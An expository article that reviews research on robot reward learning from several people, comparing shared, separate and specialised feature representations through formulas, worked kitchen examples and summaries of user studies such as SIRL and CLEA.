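# How a Robot Can Represent the Preferences of Several People

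## What it means for a robot to represent a person, and three ways to represent several

A robot arm carrying a mug of coffee from a counter to a table can take a short path or a longer one, hold the mug level or let it tilt, and pass over an open laptop or go around it. Which of these counts as doing the job well depends on the people in the kitchen, and a designer can seldom know their wishes in advance. So roboticists have the robot learn from people, who demonstrate the task, push the arm when it strays, or choose between two motions it shows them. This is usually called reward learning, because the robot learns a numerical score, or reward, that ranks possible behaviours roughly as the person would.

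Much of the research assumes one robot and one teacher, but a robot in a shared kitchen has several teachers, who can differ in what they mind and in what they notice. Two people may both notice how close the mug passes to the laptop while only one of them minds. Or one of them may never think about the laptop and instead watch whether the arm swings near anyone's face. Differences in what people notice are more fundamental, because the robot must track a quantity before it can learn how much anyone cares about it.

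*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways for a robot to represent several people, in a single sentence in an appendix. The robot can hold one representation for everyone, a separate one for each person, or a shared one that it then specialises to each person. The rest of the paper deals with one robot and one person, but it provides most of the vocabulary for comparing the three options.

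### From the kitchen to a reward

The state is the true condition of the world, in principle down to its atoms. Neither the robot nor the person in the kitchen has access to it. Each has only partial observations. The robot has joint angles, camera images and estimates of where objects are, and the person has what she sees and hears. A camera above the counter may show the robot the far side of a laptop that she can't see from the table, while she remembers filling the mug to the brim. Because a single observation gives either of them little information, Bobu and colleagues model both as using a history of observations.

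Drawing on psychology and neuroscience, Bobu and colleagues assume that a person attends to what matters for the task and ignores most of the rest. A representation is the function that turns a history of observations into the few quantities that matter, called features. For example, a robot whose only features are the mug's tilt and its distance from the laptop reduces a stream of camera images to two numbers.

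A reward function then scores behaviours using the features. In the simplest and most common version it is a weighted sum:

$$R_w(\xi) = w^\top \phi(\xi) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, the whole path of the arm, and $\phi_i(\xi)$ is the value of feature $i$ added up along that path. The reward weight $w_i$ sets how much the feature counts and whether more of it raises or lowers the reward. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this form for a simulated arm that carries coffee, with four features that matter to the task: distance to the laptop, height above the table, distance to the human, and how upright the cup stays.

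The formula separates two kinds of disagreement. If two people have the same $\phi$ but different $w$, a robot needs only one set of features and two sets of weights. If their $\phi$ differ, no choice of weights can represent them both, because the robot cannot weight a feature it lacks. Sharing a representation is therefore a much milder step than pooling a reward, since a robot can use one $\phi$ for the whole household and still keep a separate $w$ for each member. A pooled reward model, which engineers fit to everyone's answers without recording who gave them, merges the weights too.

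### How honest answers teach the wrong reward

Suppose the robot learns by preference queries: it shows a person two trajectories, A and B, and asks which she prefers. To get from answers to weights it needs an assumption about how people answer. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons of any sort, such as ranking teams from the results of their matches. For robot trajectories with a linear reward it reads

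$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{\,w^\top\phi(A)}}{e^{\,w^\top\phi(A)} + e^{\,w^\top\phi(B)}}$$

If the two trajectories have equal rewards, the person is equally likely to pick either. If A's reward is higher by 2, she picks A about 88 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 4, about 98 per cent. The model therefore allows for slips, which become rarer as the difference grows. The robot learns by looking for the weights under which the recorded answers would have been most likely.

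The answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A feature on which A and B agree cancels out, so the answer gives no information about its weight. A feature that the robot doesn't have is missing from both sides of every query, so the robot can't learn its weight from any answer.

In an invented example, Ben cares about tilt and how far the arm stays from people, but the robot tracks only tilt and distance from a laptop. The robot shows him two routes with the same tilt. Route A passes one unit farther from a woman sitting at the table, and also one unit farther from the laptop in front of her. Ben gives distance from people a weight of 2, so he picks A with probability 0.88. The robot can account for his answers perfectly by giving distance from the laptop a weight of 2, and more queries of the same sort will only make it more confident. When the woman gets up to stand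 by the stove, the robot keeps well clear of the laptop and swings the coffee past her elbow, even though Ben answered every question honestly and the robot applied the formula correctly.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes the same failure in robots that learn from physical corrections. A person pushes a robot arm that is carrying a cup, because she wants it farther from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but her push also happens to change the cup's height above the table, so the robot learns to carry cups closer to the table. This happens because the learning rule compares the trajectories before and after the push and changes each feature's weight in proportion to how much the push changed that feature, whether or not the person had it in mind.

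Their remedy was to have the robot estimate how efficient the push was. Someone who wants the cup lower can simply push it down. If she pushes it sideways and it drops only a little, this suggests that she wanted something else, so the robot discounts the correction. They compared this rule with the ordinary one in a study with 12 participants and a seven-jointed arm. When participants corrected a feature that the robot lacked, discounting brought its behaviour significantly closer to what they intended. When the robot had the feature, the two rules did about equally well. The sample was small and drawn from young adults on one campus, but the failure comes from the arithmetic and hardly depends on who does the pushing. The remedy stops the robot from unlearning what it had right, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

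A learner that keeps a probability for every possible set of weights, instead of settling on a single best guess, has the same problem. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Such a learner compares its hypotheses with each other but doesn't test whether any of them is right. In Ben's case, it spreads its belief over various weights for tilt and laptop distance, all of which are irrelevant to what he wants. They propose that the robot also estimate how well its best hypothesis explains the person's behaviour, and treat a poor fit across all hypotheses as a sign that something is missing. They acknowledge that this sign is harder to read when the robot has more features, because some combination will explain almost any single input passably and the unexplained part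 will look like human clumsiness.

Having the right feature on the list is still not enough if the person wasn't attending to it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give the example of someone who demonstrates how to carry a coffee cup, concentrates on keeping it upright, and passes the laptop at varying distances. From the demonstrations alone, a robot can't tell whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or just not attending to it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues extend this point to preference queries by adding a multiplier for each feature to the Bradley–Terry formula. When a multiplier is zero, the person answers as if that feature did not exist. They then ran a study, again with 12 participants, in which some queries included a sentence naming the feature the robot was unsure about. After ten queries per task, the robot recovered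 the reward significantly better with the sentence than without it. The experimenters had assigned the objectives, so the result concerns how well people convey a known goal and leaves open how well they convey their own. Even so, it suggests that a person's representation depends partly on what she is thinking about when the robot asks, and that a single sentence can change which features she considers.

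### A score for how well two representations fit

Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers call the agreement between the internal representations of two systems representational alignment. The concern is an old one. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, a survey of the three fields, trace it to Locke, who wondered whether one could ever find out that two people experience the same colour differently. In their 2024 paper Bobu and colleagues turned the idea into a number for a robot and a person:

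$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \big\lVert F^\top \phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H) \big\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \lambda \cdot \dim(\Phi_R)$$

$\phi_R$ is the robot's representation and $\phi_H$ is the person's. For each state $s$ (strictly, each sequence of states), $o_R$ is what the robot observes and $o_H$ is what the person observes. The matrix $F$ estimates each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the robot's features. The error is the squared distance between these estimates and the real values, summed over all states, and "min" means that $F$ is the matrix that makes this error smallest. The minus sign turns the error into a score that is at most zero. The last term subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$, chosen by the designer, for each dimension of the robot's representation.

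Because $F$ can rescale features, units don't matter. A robot that measures tilt in radians isn't penalized when the person thinks in degrees. But $F$ can only rescale features and add them together. If the robot represents distance to the laptop and the person thinks only in terms of "too close" and "fine", her feature has a step that no linear map can reproduce, so some error remains. The score also treats missing and extra features differently. The penalty for a feature that the person has and the robot lacks is the error it leaves, while the penalty for a feature that the robot has and the person lacks is exactly $\lambda$.

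Bobu and colleagues want four things from a representation, and the terms reflect the first three. It should capture every aspect relevant to the task, so that it can express the person's true objective, and the error term measures how well it does this. It should also leave out irrelevant aspects, because a learner can rely on something that merely accompanied good behaviour in training and then fail when the two no longer occur together. The penalty on dimensions is meant to prevent this. Teaching should take people little time and effort, so $F$ is linear. A neural network could in principle recover the person's features from almost any informative representation, but fitting one would take a great many labelled examples. The fourth aim, explainability, has no term. Bobu and colleagues argue that it takes little extra work once the robot can translate its features into the person's, because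 the robot can then show her examples labelled with the translation. Another tool would have to put the labels into words or pictures.

Raw camera images do badly on this score, although they contain nearly everything. They have far too many dimensions, and no linear map can recover "distance to the laptop" from pixel values. A short list of named features does very well if the list is right and badly if something is missing. Some outside evidence supports using linear maps. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that most of the computer-vision models in one comparison matched human similarity judgements poorly, and that a learned linear transformation could close much of the gap, though that work used images rather than kitchen trajectories. The survey also cites a study in which models with medium alignment to people learned new tasks less efficiently than models with either high or low alignment,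 so improving the fit does not guarantee a better robot.

The formula is more useful for scoring representations than for finding them. Computing it requires $\phi_H$, which is what the robot is trying to find out, and Bobu and colleagues concede that they have no practical way of finding the $\phi_R$ that maximises it. They instead rescored data from two earlier robot-arm experiments, in which the true features were known and numbered between one and four, with $\lambda$ set at 0.0001. Carefully taught feature sets came out better aligned than raw observations, but noisy ones lost much of that advantage. Representations that people had taught directly beat those learned without supervision, provided there was enough teaching. So the score orders single representations sensibly, at least when the true features are known. With $\lambda$ that small, the comparisons probably reflect mostly the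 error term, so they leave open how heavily to penalise an extra feature, which matters a good deal when a robot represents several people.

### The appendix on several people

The extension comes in two steps. People may sense different things, so Bobu and colleagues first define an overall observation space for $M$ people as the union of their individual ones:

$$O_H = O_{H_1} \cup \dots \cup O_{H_M}$$

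They may also represent what they sense differently. The robot could therefore align itself to a unified representation, which collects everybody's:

$$\phi_H(o_H) = \phi_{H_1}(o_H) \cup \dots \cup \phi_{H_M}(o_H)$$

The robot could instead align itself to each $\phi_{H_i}$ individually. Or it could combine the two strategies by building the unified representation and then specialising it to each person's representation.

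Bobu and colleagues propose this without giving an algorithm or running an experiment with several people, and the rescored data in the same appendix involve one set of true features at a time. Later work has also mostly studied single users. For example, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) uses preference answers to align a robot's visual representation with its end user, and in both studies by Merker and colleagues, the robot learns one reward from one participant's teaching.

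The notation needs a charitable reading. A representation produces a list of numbers, so the union of several representations presumably means listing all their features and removing duplicates. The union of observation spaces is more awkward, because it contains every observation that at least one person could have but doesn't combine what two people see at the same moment, which would require pairs of observations. The second formula also applies each person's representation to the same $o_H$, although a representation built on what one person sees may have no value for an observation that only someone else could have. This is harmless while everyone has a similar view of the room. When views differ, the formula leaves some values undefined, and a robot that ignores this will misjudge people's answers.

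"Shared" also has more than one meaning here. Bobu and colleagues' unified representation is a union, so it includes every feature that anyone uses. In much of the work that Muttenthaler and colleagues survey, researchers look for what people have in common. Neuroscientists, for example, map brain responses from different individuals into one space to find the information common to all the responses. A robot built on that principle would leave out anything that only one person cares about.

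In a third sense, a representation is shared because everyone uses it, though it may be neither the union of their features nor the overlap. This can happen when it is trained on pooled data. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) take trajectories from all users, set aside the users' good-or-bad labels, and train one encoder to predict how the robot's state will change next. The encoder is a network that compresses each moment of movement into a few numbers. They then freeze it and fit a separate reward on top for each group of like-minded users. They point out that nothing in the unlabelled trajectories specifies which features the encoder should preserve. It keeps whatever helps with prediction. They tested the method on simulated walking and running robots, where preferences are mostly about how the body moves. In a kitchen, someone might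 also care how close the arm gets to a laptop. If the arm never touches the laptop, that distance does little to predict where the arm will be next, so the encoder might discard it.

### Three people in one kitchen

An invented household shows how the options score. Ana judges the robot by the mug's tilt and its clearance from the laptop. Ben, as before, judges it by tilt and distance from people. Chloe judges it by clearance from the laptop and, because she is usually in a hurry, by path length. Together they use four features.

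Three assumptions keep the arithmetic simple. The features are uncorrelated and standardised, so each has a mean of zero and a variance of one across states. The error is averaged over states, not summed. The household's score is the sum of the three individual scores, a rule chosen for this illustration because the appendix gives none for combining scores across people. Under these assumptions, if the robot lacks a feature that Ben uses, the best linear guess at its value is always zero, and the average squared error is exactly 1. The penalty is therefore 1 for each missing feature and $\lambda$ for each dimension.

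| What the robot uses | Missing features, over all three people | Dimensions charged, over all three people | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union of four features for everyone | 0 | 12 | $-12\lambda$ |
| A separate pair for each person | 0 | 6 | $-6\lambda$ |
| One shared pair: tilt and laptop clearance | 2 | 6 | $-2-6\lambda$ |
| Union, specialised by selection, dimensions counted afterwards | 0 | 6 | $-6\lambda$ |
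| Union, specialised by selection, dimensions counted beforehand | 0 | 12 | $-12\lambda$ |

The shared pair suits Ana perfectly, but it leaves out distance from people for Ben and path length for Chloe, which gives it an error of 2. It beats the union only if $6\lambda$ is greater than 2, so an extra dimension would have to be more than a third as bad as leaving out something a person cares about ($\lambda > 1/3$). At a value like the 0.0001 that Bobu and colleagues used, the union scores much better, although the comparison is loose because their errors were on a different scale. The threshold depends heavily on that scale. The original formula sums the error over states, so with a thousand states a missing feature would add 1,000 to the error, and the threshold would rise from 1/3 to about 333 even though the kitchen was the same.

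The pair in the table is also a generous version of "what people have in common". Ben and Chloe share no features, so a robot that kept only the features common to all three people would keep none and score $-6$.

Separate pairs score as well as anything in the table because the total is a sum of individual scores. If the robot can choose the best representation for each person independently, the total can never be lower than when it has to use the same one for all three. This would be true whatever the members of the household cared about, so it isn't a point in favour of separate pairs. The order reverses if we count the penalty for dimensions once per robot instead of once per person. The union's penalty is then $4\lambda$, while that of separate pairs is still $6\lambda$, because the robot has learned tilt twice and laptop clearance twice. Counting per person makes sense if extra dimensions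 are bad because they invite spurious correlations in each person's reward, and counting per robot makes sense if they are bad because somebody has to build and check them.

Specialising the union runs into the same ambiguity. The robot holds four features and selects two for each person. This is indistinguishable from separate pairs if we count the features after the selection, and from the plain union if we count them before. The error doesn't distinguish them either, because $F$ could already ignore a feature by giving it zero weight in every guess, so any advantage of specialising must come from something outside the score.

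Assuming that features are uncorrelated makes the score look more reliable than it is in one way. In a real kitchen, people tend to sit at their laptops, so distance from people and distance from the laptop are correlated. If the correlation were 0.8, using laptop distance as a proxy would reduce the error from Ben's missing feature from 1 to 0.36. The shared pair would score much better, but a robot using it would still carry the coffee past the woman at the stove, because the score averages over all states and hers is rare.

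The score also has no term for the work of teaching the robot a representation, although it restricts $F$ to linear maps so that a finished one is easy to translate. With separate pairs, Ana and Ben each teach the robot about tilt from scratch, and the duplicated work adds nothing to the per-person total.

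## The case for one representation shared by everyone

The main attraction of a shared representation is that people don't each have to teach the robot the same features. The household teaches each feature once, and a guest who arrives later only has to show the robot how much each feature matters to her. The argument depends on the claim that people differ more in how they weigh features than in which features they use.

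*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the claim with a mug of coffee. On some mornings you want the robot to carry your favourite mug low over the table, so that it won't break if it falls. On others, steam from your meal interferes with the robot's vision and you want it to stay well above the table. A full mug should stay away from your laptop, while an espresso can sit close to it and leave the rest of the table clear. The reward weights change sign from one day to the next, but the features (height above the table and distance from the laptop) stay the same. Bobu, Liu and colleagues expect the features to stay the same when the user changes too, which is a bigger step because their examples show one person in changing circumstances.

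*Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) points out that a demonstration shows a robot how to do a task, but the robot has to infer what mattered. The paper suggests asking people first for input that teaches the representation, and only then for input that teaches a particular task. Bobu and colleagues (2024) expect this order to need less human input overall, because a representation is smaller than the task it describes and the robot can reuse it.

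### How SIRL learns features from similarity

Because people can't always list what they pay attention to, SIRL (similarity-based implicit representation learning) uses similarity queries. The robot shows a person three trajectories, and she picks the two most alike. Bobu, Liu and colleagues chose this form because people are better at relative judgements than at deciding whether two things are similar.

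Suppose trajectory A passes to the left of the laptop, B passes to the right at the same distance, and C is almost identical to A but clips the corner of the screen. A program that compares joint angles would pair A with C, but a person thinking about the laptop would pair A with B. Her answer is evidence that clearance matters and the side doesn't. It doesn't show whether she wants the mug near the laptop or far from it, so the method suits people with opposite preferences. A preference query gives the robot little information about a feature that the person doesn't care about that day.

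A neural network $\phi$ turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. Training adjusts the network so that distances between embeddings agree with people's answers. If $d$ is the squared distance between two embeddings and the person has paired A with B, the penalty for that query is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(d(A,B) - d(A,C) + \alpha,\ 0\big) + \max\big(d(A,B) - d(B,C) + \alpha,\ 0\big)$$

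This is a triplet loss, which is zero once C is farther from both A and B than they are from each other, by at least the margin $\alpha$. Take $\alpha = 1$ and an untrained network that puts A at (0, 0), B at (2, 0) and C at (0, 1). Then $d(A,B) = 4$, $d(A,C) = 1$ and $d(B,C) = 5$, so the first term is 4 and the second is 0. If training moves B to (1, 0) and C to (0, 2), both terms are zero and the query has no further effect. Over many queries, the network has to give similar embeddings to trajectories that people consider alike, even when the arm's motion looks very different.

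The robot then freezes the network so that later training doesn't change it. For each person, it collects preference queries and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a separate reward function on top of the frozen embedding. Each reward function is a small neural network rather than a weighted sum, so it can combine the embedded features in curved or stepped ways. Two people's reward functions can therefore differ in more than their weights, but neither can recover a distinction that the embedding has discarded.

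### What the simulations tested

Bobu, Liu and colleagues first tried SIRL with simulated users in two settings, each with four true features. One was a small grid with a laptop and two obstacles. The other was a seven-jointed arm working at a table beside a laptop and a person, where each trajectory was 2,037 numbers. The simulated users based their answers on the true features, while the robot received only the raw trajectories.

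The experiments compared SIRL with four other ways of getting an embedding. An autoencoder learned to compress and reconstruct trajectories without any human input. A second network learned from the preference answers of one idealised user who weighed all features equally. A multi-task network learned from the preference answers of either 10 or 50 users, sharing its early layers across them and learning a separate reward for each. The fourth was an untrained network with random weights. In each comparison, every method that used human answers got the same number of them, from 100 to 1,000.

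One test measured how well a linear map could recover the four true features from the embedding, much like the error term in the alignment score. The other gave the robot 20 new rewards to learn and checked how often it predicted the preferences correctly. With 1,000 answers, SIRL beat all the alternatives on both tests in both settings. But with 100 answers in the arm setting, its predictions were no better than chance, because the robot was using a frozen embedding that had learned almost nothing.

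The multi-task network is the most useful comparison because it is also trained to learn one representation from many people. In the grid, it recovered the features better with 10 simulated users than with 50, and with 50 it did worse than the untrained network. The total number of answers was fixed, so 1,000 answers meant 100 from each of 10 users but only 20 from each of 50. Preference answers have to help identify each user's reward as well as the common features, and 20 answers per user were too few to do either. Adding users didn't reliably help with the arm either. Similarity answers avoid this problem because they are all about the features, no matter who gives them.

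But similarity queries avoid this conflict partly because of how the simulation works. All the simulated users had the same four features and weighted them equally when judging similarity, so 50 users would have given the same answer to each similarity query as one user. The result supports using similarity queries over preference queries when people share the same features. It doesn't show whether people do share them, and if they don't, their similarity answers will also conflict.

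### Ten people and two features

For the study with real people, Bobu, Liu and colleagues simplified the arm's environment to two features, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. They recruited 10 people aged 20 to 28 from a university campus, most with a technical background. After hearing a description of the two features and some preferences a person might have, each participant answered 100 similarity queries. The researchers then assigned each participant a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that made it important for the arm to stay high above the table, and collected answers to 100 preference queries. They trained the shared embedding on all 1,000 similarity answers. They trained each participant's reward on 70 of that person's preference answers and tested it on the other 30.

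SIRL's embedding was twice as predictive of the two true features as a random embedding ($p < 0.0001$). It also led to better predictions of participants' preferences ($F(1,18) = 6.02$, $p = 0.025$). For the held-out test, Bobu, Liu and colleagues trained the embedding on nine people's similarity answers and fitted a reward for the tenth. SIRL again did better ($F(1,18) = 4.75$, $p = 0.043$), and its accuracy was almost the same as for people who had helped teach the embedding. The difference was clearer with simulated preference answers ($F(1,18) = 16.11$, $p < 0.001$), which suggests that much of the noise came from people's preference answers.

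The held-out result matters most for the shared option because a newcomer appeared to benefit from other people's teaching. The test shows that an embedding can serve people with different weights once they agree on the features. However, the instructions had already secured much of that agreement, because the newcomer had heard the same description of the same two features as everyone else. Bobu, Liu and colleagues concede that they had "almost 'engineered'" participants' internal representation, and they call for a study with less structure.

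Similarity answers may also reflect people's preferences more than the method assumes. Some participants found it hard to trade off the two features. If A and B are at the same height while A and C are equally far from the laptop, a person choosing the more similar pair has to decide whether the difference in distance or the difference in height is bigger, and her decision may depend on which feature she cares about more. If so, the embedding will partly reflect the teachers' average weights as well as their features. A newcomer with unusual weights can correct for this as long as the embedding has compressed the feature the teachers cared less about without losing it.

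The study also leaves open the choice between shared and separate representations. In the simulations, Bobu, Liu and colleagues kept training the random network while learning each reward, because this worked better. If they did the same in the study, the baseline was a crude separate representation, trained on one person's 70 preference answers. A fairer baseline would have been an embedding trained on that person's own 100 similarity answers. They had the data for this comparison but don't report it. Their simulation with 100 answers suggests that a personal embedding would have done badly, although that simulation had four features to learn and the study had only two.

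### What has followed

Later researchers have dealt with some of SIRL's weaknesses. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) introduces the most direct successor, CLEA, which learns from choices that people make anyway. In the study, 25 people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that finds objects around a room. For each signal, such as one meaning "I am searching", a participant chose a video for the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement. An interface showed up to 100 options at a time, and people tried out those that looked promising. Each person tried 73 on average. Trying an option took about 9 seconds, while answering a query that offered three options took 27.

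CLEA treats the options a person tried as similar to each other, and does the same for the options she ignored. It trains on the resulting triplets with essentially the same loss as SIRL. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić then recruited 42 different people to rank signals by their own taste. They chose signalling partly because they didn't have to tell anyone what to prefer, whereas the experimenters in the SIRL study did.

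For videos and sounds, features trained with both CLEA's loss and an autoencoder's predicted the newcomers' choices most accurately. For head movements, features trained with CLEA were only as accurate as those of a random network. With a simple linear reward, a version of CLEA came first in 13 of 15 combinations of signal type and embedding size, though 12 of those 13 winners also used an autoencoder's loss. This is better evidence than SIRL's that one group's teaching can help another, because the newcomers' preferences were their own. But the evidence comes only from students at one university, and again nobody compared the shared features with features learned separately for each person. CLEA's loss also makes the features of all the options someone ignored more similar, even if she ignored one for being too loud and another for being too cheerful.

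Other researchers have changed what they ask people. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), people described in words how two trajectories differed, whether or not they liked the difference. Someone who wants a slow robot can still report that the second motion was faster, so the answers are independent of preferences, as SIRL intended. Because a sentence can describe one feature at a time, this method may also spare people the trade-off that troubled SIRL's participants. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* extends triplets to robots that learn from video, and characterises a representation by all the judgements of relative similarity it implies.

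Newer work often assumes a shared feature space and focuses on learning each person's weights within it. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents CMA-ES-IG, an algorithm that chooses which behaviours to show a person for ranking. It samples points from a bell-shaped distribution over the feature space, groups them into clusters and shows the behaviour at the centre of each cluster. The centres are far apart, so the behaviours look different and are easier to rank. After each ranking, the distribution shifts towards the behaviours the person liked.

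Dennler, Shi and colleagues tested CMA-ES-IG with 14 people, who taught one robot arm how to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught a small tabletop robot to express happiness, sadness and anger. An autoencoder had compressed 1,000 handovers into four features and 1,500 gestures into six, and everyone used the same features. (*Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024) describes the same two tasks and dataset sizes, so the study may be older than its publication date suggests.) Participants found CMA-ES-IG easier to use than a version that didn't keep the options apart, with average ratings of 5.50 and 4.87 on a scale from 0 to 8. Overall, they preferred it to both alternatives they tried. People can evidently teach preferences over features that nobody designed by hand. But the researchers couldn't observe participants'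 true preferences, so they measured how participants experienced the teaching. A participant who cared about something the autoencoder had dropped could still have found the process pleasant.

In 2026 Kim and colleagues tested the benefit of first learning features from all users. When they replaced their shared encoder, trained on all users' trajectories without labels, with an ordinary network, average satisfaction across simulated users fell on all four simulated robots. It fell from 0.766 to 0.643 on a one-legged hopping robot, but only from 0.798 to 0.784 on a running one. Satisfaction also fell among the worst-off 30 per cent of users. For each robot, however, all the simulated users judged behaviour by the same three features. Like SIRL's simulations, the experiment therefore shows the benefit of a shared representation when people do share the same features.

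### Features that only a few people use

The main objection to a shared representation is that some people use features that others don't. A robot that learns one embedding from everyone's answers may lose a feature that few people use. If it keeps every feature that anyone uses, the representation grows with each new person, and everyone has to teach the robot using a longer list of features.

The triplet loss shows how a feature can get lost. Imagine ten people answering the same query. Nine of them pair A with B because both keep clear of the laptop. Ben pairs A with C because both stay away from people. Let $t = d(A,C) - d(A,B)$, so that a positive $t$ means the embedding agrees with the nine. If we leave out the terms involving the distance from B to C, the total loss is

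$$9\max(\alpha - t,\ 0) + \max(\alpha + t,\ 0)$$

Between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ this equals $10\alpha - 8t$, so it falls as $t$ rises. Beyond $\alpha$ only Ben's term is left, and the loss rises again. The minimum is at $t = \alpha$, where the other nine people's answers are satisfied by the full margin. Ben's answer doesn't move the embedding towards his view at all, even though it is one of the ten. A split of six to four gives the same minimum. People will seldom answer identical queries, but the same conflict arises when a network generalises across similar ones.

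A shared representation can keep a rare feature if some queries give the majority no basis for choosing. When three trajectories match in tilt and laptop clearance and differ only in how close they pass to people, the other nine can only guess, so the only pattern for the network to learn is in Ben's answers. Whether this is enough depends on how noisy the guesses are and how often such queries come up, and randomly chosen trajectories will rarely match so closely. In a study by Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, people often tried options that seemed unrelated to their own preferences, and these choices still helped predict what others liked. This suggests indirectly that someone may teach the robot a feature that she doesn't end up using herself. None of the studies described here varied how many people used a feature, so they provide no estimate of how rare one can be before the representation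 loses it.

Ben could also bypass the vote by teaching his feature directly. Bobu and Peng describe feature traces, in which a person guides the robot from a state where a feature is strongly present to one where it is absent. Ben might move the arm from beside someone's face to the far end of the counter. The robot could then add what it learned to the common list without asking whether anyone else agreed. This only works for features that a person can identify and demonstrate, and SIRL uses similarity queries partly because people can't always do that.

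Adding Ben's feature makes the list longer for everyone. The robot can give distance from people a weight of zero for Ana, but it needs data to learn that the weight is zero. In a simulation, Dennler, Shi and colleagues measured how quickly a robot learned a user's weights when the number of features grew and the amount of teaching stayed the same. Each of 100 simulated users ranked four options 30 times. The scores below give the cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights, averaged over the 30 rounds. A score of 1 means that the estimated weights are in the right proportions, and 0 means that the estimate is no help.

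| Method for choosing what to show | 4 features | 8 features | 16 features | 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.882 | 0.810 | 0.718 | 0.517 |
| The same search without spreading options apart | 0.908 | 0.847 | 0.692 | 0.457 |
| Most informative query | 0.928 | 0.849 | 0.606 | 0.374 |

Going from four features to eight adds fairly little difficulty, but 32 features are a serious burden for all three methods. A household of three with four features between them is at the low end of the table, but a manufacturer that collects features from thousands of homes could easily have more than 32.

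These simulated users cared to some extent about all their features, whereas Ana would ignore most of a long list. This probably makes little difference to the methods in the table, because they start without favouring any direction in the feature space. The preferences of a user who cares about two features out of 32 should be about as hard to learn as those of a user who cares about all of them. A learner that started by assuming most weights were zero could do better if the features matched things people actually ignore. In an embedding like SIRL's, though, a single number may mix tilt with clearance, in which case even someone who cares about only a few things needs many non-zero weights.

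With real people, extra dimensions are less consistently harmful. When Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić fitted linear rewards to participants' rankings of sounds, their best method's score fell from 0.438 with 8 dimensions to 0.175 with 128. For head movements, the same method's score rose from 0.009 to 0.377. Eight dimensions were apparently too few to capture what people noticed about a moving head, so the extra ones helped even though they required more data.

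Correlated features cause a different problem. Bobu and Peng note that irrelevant features would be harmless if all features were independent, but in practice many are related. Suppose that Ana gives laptop clearance a weight of 2 and distance from people a weight of zero, and that the two features again have a correlation of 0.8. A reward that gives each feature a weight of 1 has a correlation of 0.95 with her true reward, so the robot may well settle on it after a few noisy answers. When she leaves her laptop open on an empty table, the robot will give laptop clearance half the weight she does and may take a short cut past the laptop with the coffee. It wouldn't have made this mistake if its representation had left out Ben's feature, distance from people.

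More varied queries would help, because they could show Ana laptops without people and people without laptops. Bobu and Peng suggest that the robot could instead select a subset of features for each task. It could use a rule, such as taking the smallest set that covers what matters, or let the person point out the relevant features. Ana could take "distance from people" off her list in a few seconds. The household would still share the work of teaching features, but the robot would no longer use the same representation for everyone.

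## The case for a separate representation for each person

Instead of just letting Ana remove a feature from a common list, the robot could do without a common list and learn Ana's features only from Ana and Ben's only from Ben. Everyone would then lose the shared teaching that made a common representation attractive. The argument for accepting this loss is that people divide up the same scene differently, so a feature learned from a neighbour, or from an average of several neighbours, may be one that Ana doesn't use.

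### How much people's concepts differ

Much of the evidence concerns words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each participant got one target from a set of ten animals or ten American politicians, and compared it with all 36 pairs of the other nine. The researchers asked about every pair twice so that they could distinguish lasting differences between people from occasional mistakes. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer.

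People repeated their own answers 88 per cent of the time. The researchers then grouped the participants who had judged each word, using a statistical method that allows for inconsistent answers and adds a group only when the data justify it. With up to 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two randomly chosen people were in the same group was roughly 14 to 70 per cent for animals and 13 to 33 per cent for politicians.

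Marti and colleagues also report an average agreement of 50 per cent between people, which they take to mean that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. That reading is doubtful, and the groups are better evidence, because the figure presumably measures something other than matching answers. With only two possible answers, random pairs of people would match about half the time when opinion is evenly split and more often otherwise, yet the reported figures go down to 33 per cent for some words.

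A second experiment studied the same words by asking about features. Sixteen people listed adjectives, and 1,000 others said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two of the animals or two of the politicians. The experiment found about the same number of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

Earlier studies also suggest that people's representations differ. Among those that Marti and colleagues review, Labov found that people draw the line between cups and bowls at different heights and widths, and disagree most about unusual shapes. Tucker and Messick analysed judgements of distance, found several consistent viewpoints, and warned that an average of them might describe nobody. However, researchers in this tradition often explain such differences as different weights on shared dimensions.

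These percentages can't be applied directly to a robot in a kitchen. A question about finches has no purpose behind it, so one person may answer by size and another by habitat, even if both know about the two features. A shared representation can handle this difference by giving the same features different weights for each person. A task also narrows what people attend to, since anyone who watches a full mug pass over a laptop has a reason to think about spills. The disagreement about whether seals are graceful is more relevant, because people judged the same feature of the same animal differently. They may have meant different things by "graceful", but a robot would face the same problem with "careful" or "too close".

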